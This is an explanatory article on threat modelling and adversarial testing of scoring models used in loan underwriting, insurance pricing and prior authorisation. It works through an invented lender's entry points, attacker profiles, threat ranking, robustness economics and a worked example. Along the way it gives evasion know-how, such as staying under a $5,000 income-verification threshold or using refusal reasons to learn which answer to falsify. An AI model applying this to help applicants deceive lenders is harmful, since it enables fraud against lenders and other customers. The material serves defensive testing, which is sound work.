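# Adversarial testing and threat modelling for scoring models in underwriting and prior authorisation

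## How scoring models decide loans, insurance and treatment requests

A scoring model turns the data in an application into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Lenders and insurers use scoring models in underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend to or insure someone, and on what terms. Health plans use comparable software in prior authorisation, the approval a plan requires before it covers certain treatments. In all three settings, the people who supply the data usually want a particular answer and control at least some of the data.

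Threat modelling and adversarial testing address that problem. Threat modelling systematically sets out who might attack such a system, what they want, what they can reach and which defences matter. In adversarial testing, testers change inputs to find out, before an attacker does, which changes produce a favourable result that the facts do not support. Both practices start by tracing the route an application takes from form to decision, because the applicant supplies only some of the data.

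### A loan application

Someone applying online for a personal loan enters their name, address, employer, income and the amount they want. *Underwriting Automation*, a guide from the lending software vendor Vergent LMS, describes a typical order for the steps that follow. The software screens for identity and fraud, and for online applications it may also examine the device. It then pulls a report from one or more credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing and repayment. To check income, some lenders then read pay stubs, query a payroll service or analyse bank statements, while others accept the stated figure if it looks reasonable. The application goes to the scoring model only after it passes the lender's policy rules, such as a minimum income.

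By that point the raw answers have become features, the model's inputs. Some features are copied from the form. Others are calculated, such as the debt-to-income ratio, which divides a person's debt payments by their income. The data is tabular, meaning that each application has a row and each feature has a named column.

The score can be very simple. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's manual for examiners with text dating from March 2007, describes the scorecard, which gives each answer a set number of points and adds them up. Typical items are time in the current job, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income. To build a scorecard, a modeller takes a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 whose accounts went well, 1,000 whose accounts went badly and about 750 who were rejected, and looks for the characteristics that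 separate good accounts from bad. Newer models may replace the points table with a neural network or a large set of decision trees, but the output is used in the same way.

Most scores only rank people. The classic FICO score, the best-known American credit score, runs from 300 to 850 and ranks consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. A lender that wants a probability of default has to calibrate the score against its own loan history.

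Lenders use a cut-off to turn a score into a decision. Where a higher score means lower risk, the lender grants credit to applicants who score at or above the cut-off and refuses those below it. Lenders set the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Some use two scores, one from the application and one from the credit bureau, and approve an applicant outright only when both meet their cut-offs. An applicant who inflates an answer on the form can then raise the application score and still miss outright approval, because the false answer doesn't change the bureau score.

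Many systems have more than two outcomes. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the 2007 manual, describes banks that set one range of scores for automatic approval and another for automatic decline, and that may refer applicants outside the approval range to a person. Separate rules can count against an applicant whatever the score, for instance if the bureau report shows a bankruptcy. Staff can also reverse the system's recommendation, which the industry calls an override. The manual for Oracle's lending software describes a system that rejects some applications automatically and queues others for an underwriter, who verifies the applicant's details and the bureau data and checks the debt-to-income ratio.

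The share of loans that never reach such a queue varies by lender. Upstart (2026), whose models serve more than 100 American banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated. The company counts a personal loan as automated if nobody on its side was involved between the first rate request and the payment of the money. For car and home equity loans, it applies this test only up to approval. The percentage covers only completed loans, so it doesn't show how the company handled failed applications. Only 19.7% of the rate enquiries that Upstart judged legitimate became loans.

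### An insurance quote

An insurance quote is usually quicker for the customer. On the website of Root, an American car insurer, visitors entered limited personal information and the quoting tool filled in further details, including driver's licence numbers, according to the New York attorney general's announcement *Attorney General James Secures $975,000 from Auto Insurance Company Over Data Breach* (2025). An insurer computes features and a measure of risk from what the visitor typed and the data it has looked up, then returns a price, declines or passes the case to an underwriter.

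If a decision depends on a single cut-off, changing an answer helps an applicant only if it moves the score past that cut-off. But when the price depends on the score, even a small improvement can save money, so people who would qualify anyway also have a reason to slightly misstate their answers. Borrowers have the same incentive when lenders set interest rates by score.

Insurers also obtain scores from one another. *The risk of adversarial example attack to predictive model security* (Heaton, 2019) described models that had become products, with one company sending a policy application over the internet and another company's model returning a risk score. The companies connect through a scoring API, a software interface that takes data from a form, broker, partner or clinic and returns a score, quote or decision. The API's operator often exchanges data with another firm's computer and has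 no contact with the applicant.

It is unclear how many insurers underwrite this way. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memorandum on surveys by US state regulators, reports that 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used machine learning, planned to use it or planned to explore it. Those figures include companies that only had plans, and they cover marketing and fraud detection as well as underwriting. The surveys also defined machine learning differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

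### Prior authorisation and the automatic lane

In prior authorisation, a clinic normally applies on a patient's behalf. It submits codes for the diagnosis and the proposed treatment, with supporting records. Software approves the straightforward requests and sends the rest to a clinician at the health plan.

In August 2025, insurers told state regulators that their target was to approve 80% of complete files within minutes by 2027, up from about 20%, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). Among insurers selling individual plans, Humphreys counted 52 that reported using AI to approve requests but only nine that reported using it to deny them. Four US states passed bills in 2025 to stop health plans from using AI to deny treatment requests, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence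 Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

The plans therefore have some basis for saying that AI does not deny care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners accepted this point but added that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Ensemble manages billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has an interest in the dispute. But the plans' own description supports Sutter's claim, because requests that the software does not approve go to the only people who can refuse them.

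Automatic approval is the part of the process worth manipulating, in lending and insurance as much as in health care, because whoever gets it receives a favourable decision quickly and avoids the stage at which a person might ask for a payslip or read the patient's chart. Felipe Almeida writes on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank that people attack a model when they can control some of its features and gain from a different output. Almeida considers real-time systems especially exposed because users who get an immediate answer can learn by trial and error, and the money may be gone before anyone at the bank notices a pattern.

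### Four ways an input can change

Suppose an applicant pays $1,800 a month towards debts and reports a monthly income of $5,000, up from $4,000 last year. The debt-to-income ratio falls from 45% to 36% and the score goes up. At least four different events could explain the higher reported income.

The applicant may have made an honest error, such as entering income before tax where the lender wanted income after tax. Their finances may have improved, for example through a pay rise. They may have presented the same finances better, by including a regular bonus that the form allows and that last year's application left out. Or they may have made up the extra $1,000. The model receives the same numbers in all four cases and returns the same score, though the chance of repayment has improved only for the person with the pay rise.

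Errors can also come from someone other than the applicant and lower the applicant's score. The FDIC manual describes banks that failed to report customers' credit limits to the bureaus. The scoring model could then substitute the customer's highest past balance for the missing limit, which made the customer appear to be using more of the available credit and lowered the score.

Clinics routinely tailor how they present prior authorisation requests. TechTarget reports that they spend time adding clinical detail in the hope that the software will approve a request, without knowing which details count, because plans often treat their criteria as proprietary. This is not lying if the patient's condition is as the record describes. In upcoding, by contrast, the provider enters a code for a more serious condition or a costlier service than the facts support. Humphreys lists upcoding among the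 deviations from legitimate behaviour that insurers use models to find. Many cases between the two are hard to classify, such as a note that describes a borderline symptom in the strongest available words.

A tester has to decide whether an altered feature represents a lie or a real change in the applicant's finances, because the data alone do not show which. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, altered features such as income and card balances in the records of past loans, then measured how well models still separated repaid loans from unrepaid ones. The method keeps each loan's original outcome, which is reasonable if the altered income represents a lie, since lying about income does not help a borrower repay. It would be wrong for a borrower who had really paid down a card, because that borrower's chance of repaying the loan would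 also have changed.

The remedies differ too. A clearer question on the form may prevent honest errors, and checking documents catches some false statements. If the problem is presentation, the lender may need a tighter definition of income, or may decide that the bonus was relevant after all. Real improvement needs no defence. A lender that treated every score-raising change as an attack, and made its model less sensitive to all of them, would ignore borrowers who had reduced their debts. Almeida does recommend removing features that people exploit or reducing their influence, but as a trade-off that sacrifices some predictive performance.

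### Why rows of data differ from images

Much of the early research on adversarial inputs, which someone changes on purpose to get the result they want from a model, dealt with images. Heaton describes 2017 work at Kyushu University in Japan in which changing one carefully chosen pixel could make a neural network misclassify an image. Random changes usually have little effect. A colour image 200 pixels square contains 120,000 numbers. An attacker who holds the file can alter any of them, and a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

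A loan application gives an attacker much less to change. Niewzwaag and colleagues used data on 396,030 loans from the American peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, with 28 features for each loan. Their simulated attackers could alter only the six "mutable" features, those an applicant could plausibly change or misstate: annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, the share of that credit in use, the purpose of the loan and the postcode.

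Examiners from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found car lenders whose scoring models in some cases used more than a thousand input variables (*Supervisory Highlights*, 2025). Who supplies each variable matters more than how many there are. An applicant may be less able to influence a thousand variables from a credit bureau than five answers on a form, although paying off a card or opening a new account will eventually change the bureau's data too.

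The columns also depend on one another. Someone who raises their stated income must also lower their debt-to-income ratio to match, or a simple calculation will expose the inconsistency. Testers call such rules domain constraints. Software commonly stores a category as a set of columns, with a one in the column that applies and zeros elsewhere. A method borrowed from image research could put 0.4 in the column for home buyers, which is not a valid value. Real data can contain implausible values too. Before cleaning, the Lending Club records included a debt-to-income ratio of 9,999 and an annual income of more than $8.7 million. Niewzwaag and colleagues warn that unrestricted changes easily create unrealistic applicants. A test that succeeds with an impossible applicant is poor evidence about real ones.

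Two lenders with the same model can face quite different attacks, because how easily a feature can be manipulated depends partly on how the lender verifies it. Income is easy to misstate when the lender accepts the applicant's stated figure and much harder when the figure comes from a payroll service. The FDIC manual lists checks on names, addresses, Social Security numbers and duplicate applications. According to the manual, the level of verification usually depends on the loan's risk and the bank's appetite for risk.

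### Evasion, extraction and data theft

Evasion means getting a favourable decision from a finished model by changing the input rather than the model. An applicant who invents $1,000 of income to get a loan is one example. In training-data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker corrupts the records a lender uses to build a model.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to many queries. A competitor could use the copy to avoid the cost of developing its own, and a fraudster could test false applications on it before sending one to the lender. Evasion can also begin with repeated queries. Heaton describes an attacker who breaks into the systems of an insurer's client, sends many requests through the client's connection and uses the responses to plan an attack. The early queries might look the same whether the attacker wants to copy the model or get a single good score.

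Attackers can steal data through a scoring API without manipulating the model. According to *Attorney General James Secures $975,000 from Auto Insurance Company Over Data Breach*, Root's quoting tool put full driver's licence numbers into a PDF at the end of each quote, and in January 2021 the company discovered that outsiders were exploiting the weakness. In October 2025 New York's financial regulator announced penalties of more than $19 million against eight other car insurers whose failings had let hackers reach licence numbers and dates of birth, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Fines Auto Insurance Companies $19 Million Over Data Breaches* (2025). Even a model that resisted every false answer would not have protected the licence numbers, because a thief who wants them isn't trying to get a low premium.

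## How a threat model for a scoring API is built

Building a threat model for a scoring API takes six steps. The team lists what is worth protecting, diagrams how data moves, lists the places where outsiders can send or receive data, describes the likely attackers, ranks the threats, and gives each threat a control and a test. Security engineers and data scientists need to do this together because their skills typically don't overlap, as Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) observed in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*.

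This example uses an invented online lender that makes unsecured personal loans of up to $15,000 and approves most applications without human review. It accepts whatever income the applicant states for loans under $5,000 and queries a payroll service for larger loans.

### Assets, data flows and entry points

The lender's most obvious asset is the money it lends. It also holds personal data, including data it fetches about people who have only asked for a quote. The lender's model and cut-offs would be useful to a competitor or a fraudster. The list of assets should also include the loan history that will train the next model and the lender's ability to keep taking applications.

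Next, the team draws the route the data takes. This lender follows the usual order for a personal loan, with an extra step at each end. Before the other checks, its server sends the applicant's name and address to a prefill vendor, a company that supplies details such as past addresses and employer so that the applicant has less to type. After the model scores the application, pricing software sends an interest rate to the applicant's browser.

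A trust boundary is any point on this route where data passes between systems controlled by different parties. The lender has one at the web form and one at each vendor and partner. To review these boundaries, Marshall and colleagues ask whether the team has defined a well-formed input, what happens to an input that doesn't fit, and whether the model returns raw confidence scores that a caller could record. They also tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised the data provider, and to work out how the team would notice.

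The lender has six entry points, and each gives an attacker something different:

- The consumer form accepts anyone and returns a rate or a refusal within seconds.
- The agent portal lets a broker apply for many people under one login, so a hundred applications in a day may look normal.
- The price-comparison feed sends outline applications and expects an immediate rate. These enquiries usually leave no mark on a person's credit score, so repeating them costs the sender almost nothing.
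- The partner API serves other companies' software. The partner holds the access key, and the lender may never deal with the applicant directly.
- The prefill service returns personal data in exchange for a name and address, which is the weakness that attackers exploited at the New York insurers.
- The explanation endpoint returns the main reasons for a refusal. "Debt-to-income ratio too high" helps an honest applicant, and it also tells a dishonest one which answer to change.

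### Who might attack, and with what

A description of an attacker needs to include their goal, knowledge, means of access and budget. Without those details, teams tend to imagine an attacker with complete knowledge and unlimited money.

| Actor | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A loan or a lower rate | Refusal reasons, advice from friends and forums | Consumer form, a few attempts | An evening |
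| Broker | Commission on completed loans | Results of hundreds of earlier applications | Agent portal | Staff time, with a contract at stake |
| Fraud ring | Cash it will never repay | Results of its own trials, perhaps leaked rules | Stolen or invented identities, any channel | Thousands of dollars and several weeks |
| Competitor | A copy of the model or its prices | Its own loan data and models | Comparison feed or a partner's key | Engineers' time, with a lawsuit as the risk |
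| Insider | A bribe or a favour for someone | Cut-offs, features and override rules | Internal systems | Very little |

An applicant is a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs. An insider may have close to white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model. Brokers and fraud rings fall between the two, with what researchers call grey-box access.

An attacker's knowledge of the model greatly affects the chance of success. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, cites research in which grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. The paper discusses these figures in connection with image recognition, so they don't predict success against a loan model. But the gap suggests that an insider who sells the feature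 list and cut-offs to a fraud ring may do more damage than one who pushes through a few bad loans.

### The lender's feature table

The team then goes through the model's inputs. The lender knows how it checks each one and can estimate how much money or effort an attacker would need to falsify it.

| Input | Source | Who can change it | How the lender verifies it | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
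| Monthly income | Application form | Applicant, broker | Payroll service for loans of $5,000 or more, otherwise no check | Nothing on a small loan, a forged payroll record on a larger one |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Lender's calculation from stated income and bureau debts | Anyone who can change the income | Lender recalculates it | The same as changing income |
| Loan purpose | Application form | Applicant, broker | No check | Nothing |
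| Time in current job | Application form | Applicant, broker | Calls to a small sample of employers | Nothing, unless the lender calls |
| Postcode | Form and prefill vendor | Applicant, broker | Match with the bureau's address | Rent on a mailing address and a wait for the bureau to update |
| Share of card credit in use | Credit bureau | Applicant, by paying down a card | Bureau report | Real money, at least until the next card statement |
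| Missed payments in two years | Credit bureau | Applicant, slowly; a fraud ring, by using someone else's identity | Bureau report and identity check | Years of prompt payment, or the price of a stolen identity |
| Device history | Device-screening vendor | Fraud ring | Vendor's own records | An old phone or a rented connection |

The table shows two weaknesses that a list of features would not. One is the $5,000 threshold. An applicant who invented $1,000 of monthly income would be caught on a $6,000 loan but not on a $4,900 one, so an attacker who learns the threshold will ask for a loan below it.

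Although applicants don't supply the bureau data, someone who applies under a stolen identity replaces all of those columns at once with true data about a different person. The row satisfies every domain constraint and the model may score it correctly, so only an identity check can reveal the problem.

### What the published frameworks add

Published lists of threats help a team find threats its members would overlook. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and a team considers each at every trust boundary. At the agent portal, spoofing would be someone logging in with a broker's stolen password. Repudiation would be a broker denying that they sent an application, and elevation of privilege would be a broker's login giving access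 to the lender's administration screens.

STRIDE fits less well when a person uses their own account to enter a false income in a valid form. Marshall and colleagues match each of 11 machine learning threats to a "traditional parallel", and some matches are awkward. They compare targeted evasion to remote elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model. For model extraction, they suggest a mixture of tampering and information disclosure, followed by a question mark.

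The practical advice in the Microsoft guidance has aged better than its categories. It includes enforcing a minimum time between calls, rounding the scores that callers receive, and returning only as much information as they need. Most entries have a default severity. Targeted evasion is rated critical, while model extraction is rated important if the model has a security role and moderate otherwise. A companion triage list, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), refers readers to a separate Microsoft severity classification for AI systems. A team should consult that classification before adopting these ratings.

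*ATLAS* (2020), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes attacks as a series of stages. Release 2026.07 lists 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, with the techniques attackers use for each. It tags techniques by type of system, and a scoring model belongs under "Predictive AI". It also labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps a team separate speculative threats from established ones.

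ATLAS is most useful to the lender for identifying what an attacker can do before submitting the first application. An attacker can train a stand-in model on public data that resemble the lender's and try out false applications on it. The Lending Club records would be an obvious place to start. The lender can't see any of this work, even by monitoring its API.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced monthly ATLAS releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group were among the contributors, but Cunningham and Dotter highlight coverage of language models and AI agents. Even MITRE's entry on evasion, *Evade AI Model*, uses examples from malware detection and biometric login.

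A newer MITRE project fits the fraud ring better. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) introduced the Fight Fraud Framework, a catalogue of fraudsters' tactics and techniques. According to SecurityWeek, the framework adds two tactics to those in MITRE's general catalogue of cyberattacks. Positioning covers collecting and manipulating data after a break-in, and monetization covers turning what the attacker has gained into usable value. Monetization gives a lender a chance to act even after the model approves a bad loan, because the ring still has to receive the money somewhere.

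*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) provides common definitions of attacks. It is the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST. ExecutiveGov lists the main classes as evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse attacks. According to NIST, the guidelines are voluntary, and the 2025 edition added an index of attacks and mitigations. A lender can cite an index entry in a contract with a model vendor so that both mean the same thing by "evasion". The taxonomy doesn't establish which attack the lender should worry about first.

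OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, covers the API itself. Several entries in the 2023 edition of its API Security Top 10 apply to the lender: broken authentication, responses that contain fields the caller shouldn't see, automated abuse of a legitimate business process, and too much trust in data from other companies' APIs. For the model, OWASP's *2. Threats through use* recommends tools that detect input significantly different from what the system normally receives. Such a tool would catch an annual income of $8 million but miss the applicant who claims $5,000 a month, because thousands of honest applicants earn that much.

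### Ranking the lender's threats

The team can now rank threats by how easy they are to carry out, how much they would harm the lender or its customers if they succeeded, and whether anyone has recorded such an attack. The order below assumes the lender has not yet added any controls.

1. A fraud ring harvests personal data through the prefill service. It needs names and addresses and no knowledge of the model. Attackers have already done this to insurers' quoting tools. The victims may never have heard of the lender, and nobody can take the data back.
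2. A fraud ring finds a set of answers that wins approval and reuses it with many identities. The lender loses nearly the whole of each loan. This ranks below data theft because the ring must also pass identity checks and collect the money, which takes effort and leaves a trail.
3. A broker inflates clients' incomes. The broker has legitimate access, earns commission and learns from hundreds of results. Some of the borrowers will still repay, so the average loss per loan is smaller than with a fraud ring.
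4. Individual applicants overstate their income on loans under $5,000. This is probably the most common threat on the list, and it costs them nothing. But the loans are small, many of the borrowers repay, and each applicant makes only a few attempts. A lender without brokers would move this up to third.
5. A competitor copies the model. The lender loses some commercial advantage and no loan money. Raff and colleagues doubt the motive, since a stolen model is never better than the original and building a new one may be easier. The threat stays on the list because a fraud ring could use a copy to rehearse.

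Training-data poisoning is not on the list. To poison this lender's model, someone would have to take out loans on enough accounts to influence the next version, and control how those loans perform for months. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for the average company. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called it the greatest security threat in machine learning, but they had in mind models that learn from public or unchecked data. A lender that buys training data from outside should reconsider whether to include poisoning.

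Each threat then gets a control and a test of whether the control works.

| Threat | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft through prefill | Show fetched data only to people who have proved their identity | Request quotes for consenting staff from an unfamiliar device and inspect every field in the response |
| Fraud ring's tuned applications | Check identity, limit repeat quotes, pay only into an account in the applicant's name | Vary one answer at a time and record how many attempts it takes to win approval, and whether anyone notices |
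| Broker's inflated incomes | Compare stated with verified income for each broker | Verify a random sample of every broker's approved loans |
| Applicants' overstated incomes | Query the payroll service for a random share of small loans | Raise the income in past applications, recalculate the ratio and count refusals that become approvals |
| Copied model | Require access keys, round the scores, cap queries | Try to train a copy within the permitted number of queries |

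### Calculating the ranking with FRAME

Another team might rank those five threats differently, and a small lender may employ nobody who knows this field. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a tool that calculates a ranking for system owners who understand their own software but not attacks on machine learning.

The owner chooses one attacker and fills in a questionnaire. The first questions cover what the model does, what data it takes and how it works. Later questions cover how easily that attacker could, for example, manipulate inputs or see the model's outputs, and how severe various harms would be. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system. The owner's answers on feasibility and severity are converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

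FRAME combines these with a table, developed with expert input, that links each type of attack to the conditions it requires and the harm it causes. It also draws on a database of success rates from published experiments. For an attack that works only through software, the calculation is:

risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

In FRAME, an attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 60% and an impact of 0.75 scores 3.6 out of 10. FRAME calculates feasibility by multiplying the scores for all the conditions an attack needs, taking the logarithm and rescaling the result against the other attacks. The published impact formula appears to contain a mistake. It subtracts each severity from one and multiplies the results, so worse harms would lower the score, but the accompanying text describes the opposite.

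The success rates are a bigger problem for a lender. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the database and cybersecurity for 21%. When FRAME finds no close match for a system, it relaxes its criteria and includes less similar experiments at a lower weight. FRAME's score for a loan model could therefore depend partly on attacks against image classifiers, which can alter inputs that no loan applicant controls. Shapira and colleagues extracted the records with GPT-4o, then checked 50 at random and found an average accuracy score of 0.8.

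FRAME was tried on six working systems: a model that scores product reviews, a malware classifier for email, traffic steering in a mobile network, an image quality ranker, a satellite beam controller and a product relevance classifier. None made decisions about loans, insurance or treatment. The review scorer comes closest, because people who gain from a good score also write the input. For an attacker posing as a buyer, FRAME scored repeated trial and error at 5.98, practice on a stand-in model at 5.59 and copying the model at 2.68. In the invented lender's list, tuned applications also rank well above model theft.

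Developers and researchers who worked with each system then said whether they agreed that FRAME's top five threats were the most significant. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also discussed the results and completed a joint questionnaire. On average, they rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10. Shapira and colleagues describe this as independent agreement, but the specialists had seen FRAME's ranking before they rated it. Having them rank the threats first and then comparing the two lists would have been a stronger test. The specialists also suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, which would matter to any lender because a large number may attract attention.

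FRAME can also recalculate risk after a defence, but lenders should be careful with the result because it makes the defence look better than it is. Shapira and colleagues multiply an attack's original score by its success rate after adversarial retraining (further training of the model on altered inputs), but the original score already includes a success rate. If retraining cuts success from 60% to 30%, the risk should halve, but this method reduces it by 70%.

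### When a robust model is worth its cost

None of the controls in the lender's table changes the model. The lender could instead build a robust model, one that is rarely fooled by altered inputs. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't, because by their account robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary cases. They think many attacks are either too unlikely to justify this or can be stopped more cheaply in other ways.

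They express the choice as a break-even calculation. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy the company gives up for robustness. If every error costs the same, a robust model is worth using only when *p* × *A* is greater than *z*, before counting the cost of training. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

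The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks fool the robust one no more often than ordinary inputs do. Both assumptions favour robustness. Equal costs do not, and Raff and colleagues use loans to explain why. A lender can often recover money from a borrower who was approved by mistake, but a fraudster may have sent it to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs *c*ₐ and an ordinary error costs *c*ₙ, the robust model pays when:

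*c*ₐ / *c*ₙ > *z*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(*A* − *z*))

Suppose the invented lender's model is 90% accurate, a robust version would be 89% accurate, and attacks make up 0.5% of applications. An ordinary error costs $1,000 and a successful attack costs $8,000. The actual cost ratio of 8 is above the break-even ratio of 2.2, so the robust model costs the lender less. If extra identity and income checks stopped four in five attacks before they reached the model, *p* would fall to 0.1%. The break-even ratio would then rise to 11.2, which is above 8, so the ordinary model would cost less.

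| Expected cost of errors per application | Without extra checks | With extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $139.50 | $107.90 |
| Robust model | $113.85 | $110.77 |

The best choice is the ordinary model with the extra checks, provided they cost less than $5.95 per application, but the margin is thin. If each successful attack costs $15,000, the lender's largest loan, the actual ratio is 15 and the robust model is the better choice even with the checks, as long as its training cost is less than the gain. The lender would also want separate costs for refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one, because a single accuracy figure treats these errors as equal.

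Raff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to kinds of attack. They rate evasion by black-box and grey-box attackers as realistic and model theft as solvable by other means, though these ratings rest on their own judgement. They also reviewed eight cases, most of them from ATLAS. Among these, robust methods looked most useful where a breach had already exposed a system, or where customers could take the software apart, as happened with the antivirus product Cylance. The lender keeps its model on its own servers, so a closer parallel is a Chinese government tax office, where criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check and obtain $77 million. Raff and colleagues' preferred remedy is in-person registration and a cryptographic key.

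But they make an exception for banks and other financial institutions, because the potential reward makes attacks a continuous threat. They advise these companies to start with a risk assessment that lists plausible attacks on each model, and then to make the highest-risk models more robust. They also expect that as a company fixes its other weaknesses, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left.

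Testing is therefore easier to justify than a robust model. It doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and without it the lender would be guessing at the numbers in the calculation. Raff and colleagues recommend that every company verify a random sample of its model's decisions, because this gives an upper bound on *p*. The sample has to be large. If the lender thoroughly checked 300 random applications and found no attacks, it could be about 95% confident that *p* was below 1%. To support the 0.1% in the example, it would need to check about 3,000 and find none.

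Tests on altered applications show which false answers change decisions. If a small increase in stated income turned many refusals into approvals on loans under $5,000, the lender could extend its payroll check to those loans without changing the model. If altering an input that nobody can verify, such as loan purpose, had the same effect, the lender would have to reduce that input's influence or train a model that resists the change.

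## How an adversarial input test for a tabular model works

An adversarial input test starts with an application that the model declines. The tester looks for a change that turns the decline into an approval, that an applicant could plausibly make, and that the lender's checks would miss. A computer can try thousands of changes in minutes, so the tester first has to define precisely which ones count as plausible.

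### The formal problem

Let *x* be a declined application, *f*(*x*) the model's estimate of the probability of default, and *t* the cut-off, so that the lender approves any application with *f*(*x*) below *t*. The tester has to find an altered application *x*′ that meets four conditions:

1. *f*(*x*′) < *t*, so the lender approves it.
2. *x*′ has the same value as *x* in every immutable feature.
3. *x*′ satisfies every domain constraint.
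4. *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *B*, where *c* is the cost of turning *x* into *x*′ and *B* is the attacker's budget.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem in terms of mutable features and domain constraints, but uses mathematical distance to limit the size of the change. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) argues for limiting the cost of the change instead.

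Which features are immutable depends on the attacker. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used Lending Club's loan records and held fixed 19 features that the lender controls. Niewzwaag and colleagues also used Lending Club records but let attackers change only six features. A test for fraud rings that use stolen identities needs yet another list of immutable features.

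Some domain constraints limit a single feature to a range or a type. The number of missed payments must be a whole number, and a loan must have exactly one purpose. Constraints that relate features to each other are harder to satisfy. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the example of total debt, which must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) gives another example, that the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts.

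The 2021 tests on Lending Club data included 10 such relationships, seven of them non-linear. One is the formula for the monthly instalment:

instalment = *L* × *R* × (1 + *R*)ᵀ / ((1 + *R*)ᵀ − 1)

Here *L* is the loan amount, *R* the monthly interest rate and *T* the number of months. On $10,000 at 1% a month, the instalment is $332 over 36 months and $222 over 60. If a tester changes the term but not the instalment, the test input describes a loan that no lender would offer.

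### A worked example

Suppose a very simple scoring model has two inputs, the debt-to-income ratio (DTI) as a percentage and yearly income in thousands of dollars. It calculates the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

log-odds = −1.2 + 0.05 × DTI − 0.01 × income

The lender approves applications with a default probability below 0.40. An applicant earns $50,000 a year and pays $15,000 a year towards debts, so their debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is 30%. The model puts the log-odds of default at −0.2, which is a probability of 0.45, so the lender declines the application.

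| Stated income | DTI | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (true) | 30.0% | 0.450 | Decline |
| $55,000 | 27.3% | 0.405 | Decline |
| $57,500 | 26.1% | 0.384 | Approve |
| $60,000 | 25.0% | 0.366 | Approve |
| $60,000, DTI not recalculated | 30.0% | 0.426 | Decline |

The last two rows use the same false income. A tester who raises the income to $60,000 but forgets to recalculate the DTI will see the model decline the application, and may conclude that it withstands a 20% overstatement. With the DTI left at 30%, the applicant would have to claim about $70,500 to be approved, an overstatement of 41%. With the DTI recalculated, the break-even income is about $55,600, an overstatement of 11%. Near the true income, an extra $1,000 lowers the log-odds by 0.01 directly and by about 0.03 through the DTI, so a test that leaves the DTI unchanged misses three quarters of the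 effect.

Ignoring the constraint can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a tester leaves income at $50,000 and lowers only the DTI, the model approves the application once the DTI falls to about 25.9%. Someone with $15,000 of debt payments could not submit that application if the lender calculates the ratio itself, but could if a partner company calculates it and the lender accepts the figure. A domain constraint restricts an attacker only when some part of the lender's system enforces it.

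The lender can also use the break-even figure to decide how closely to verify income. Lenders may accept a small gap between the stated and verified figures, because pay varies from month to month. This applicant would pass with a tolerance of 15% but not 10%. With a 10% tolerance, though, anyone with the same debts and a true income above about $50,500 could state the break-even income and still pass the check. If someone at the bottom of that range stated their true income, the model would give a default probability of about 0.445. The tolerance therefore raises the lender's effective cut-off from 0.40 to about 0.445 for people who use all of it. Scoring the verified income instead of the stated one would remove the problem.

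### Why distance is a poor measure of cost

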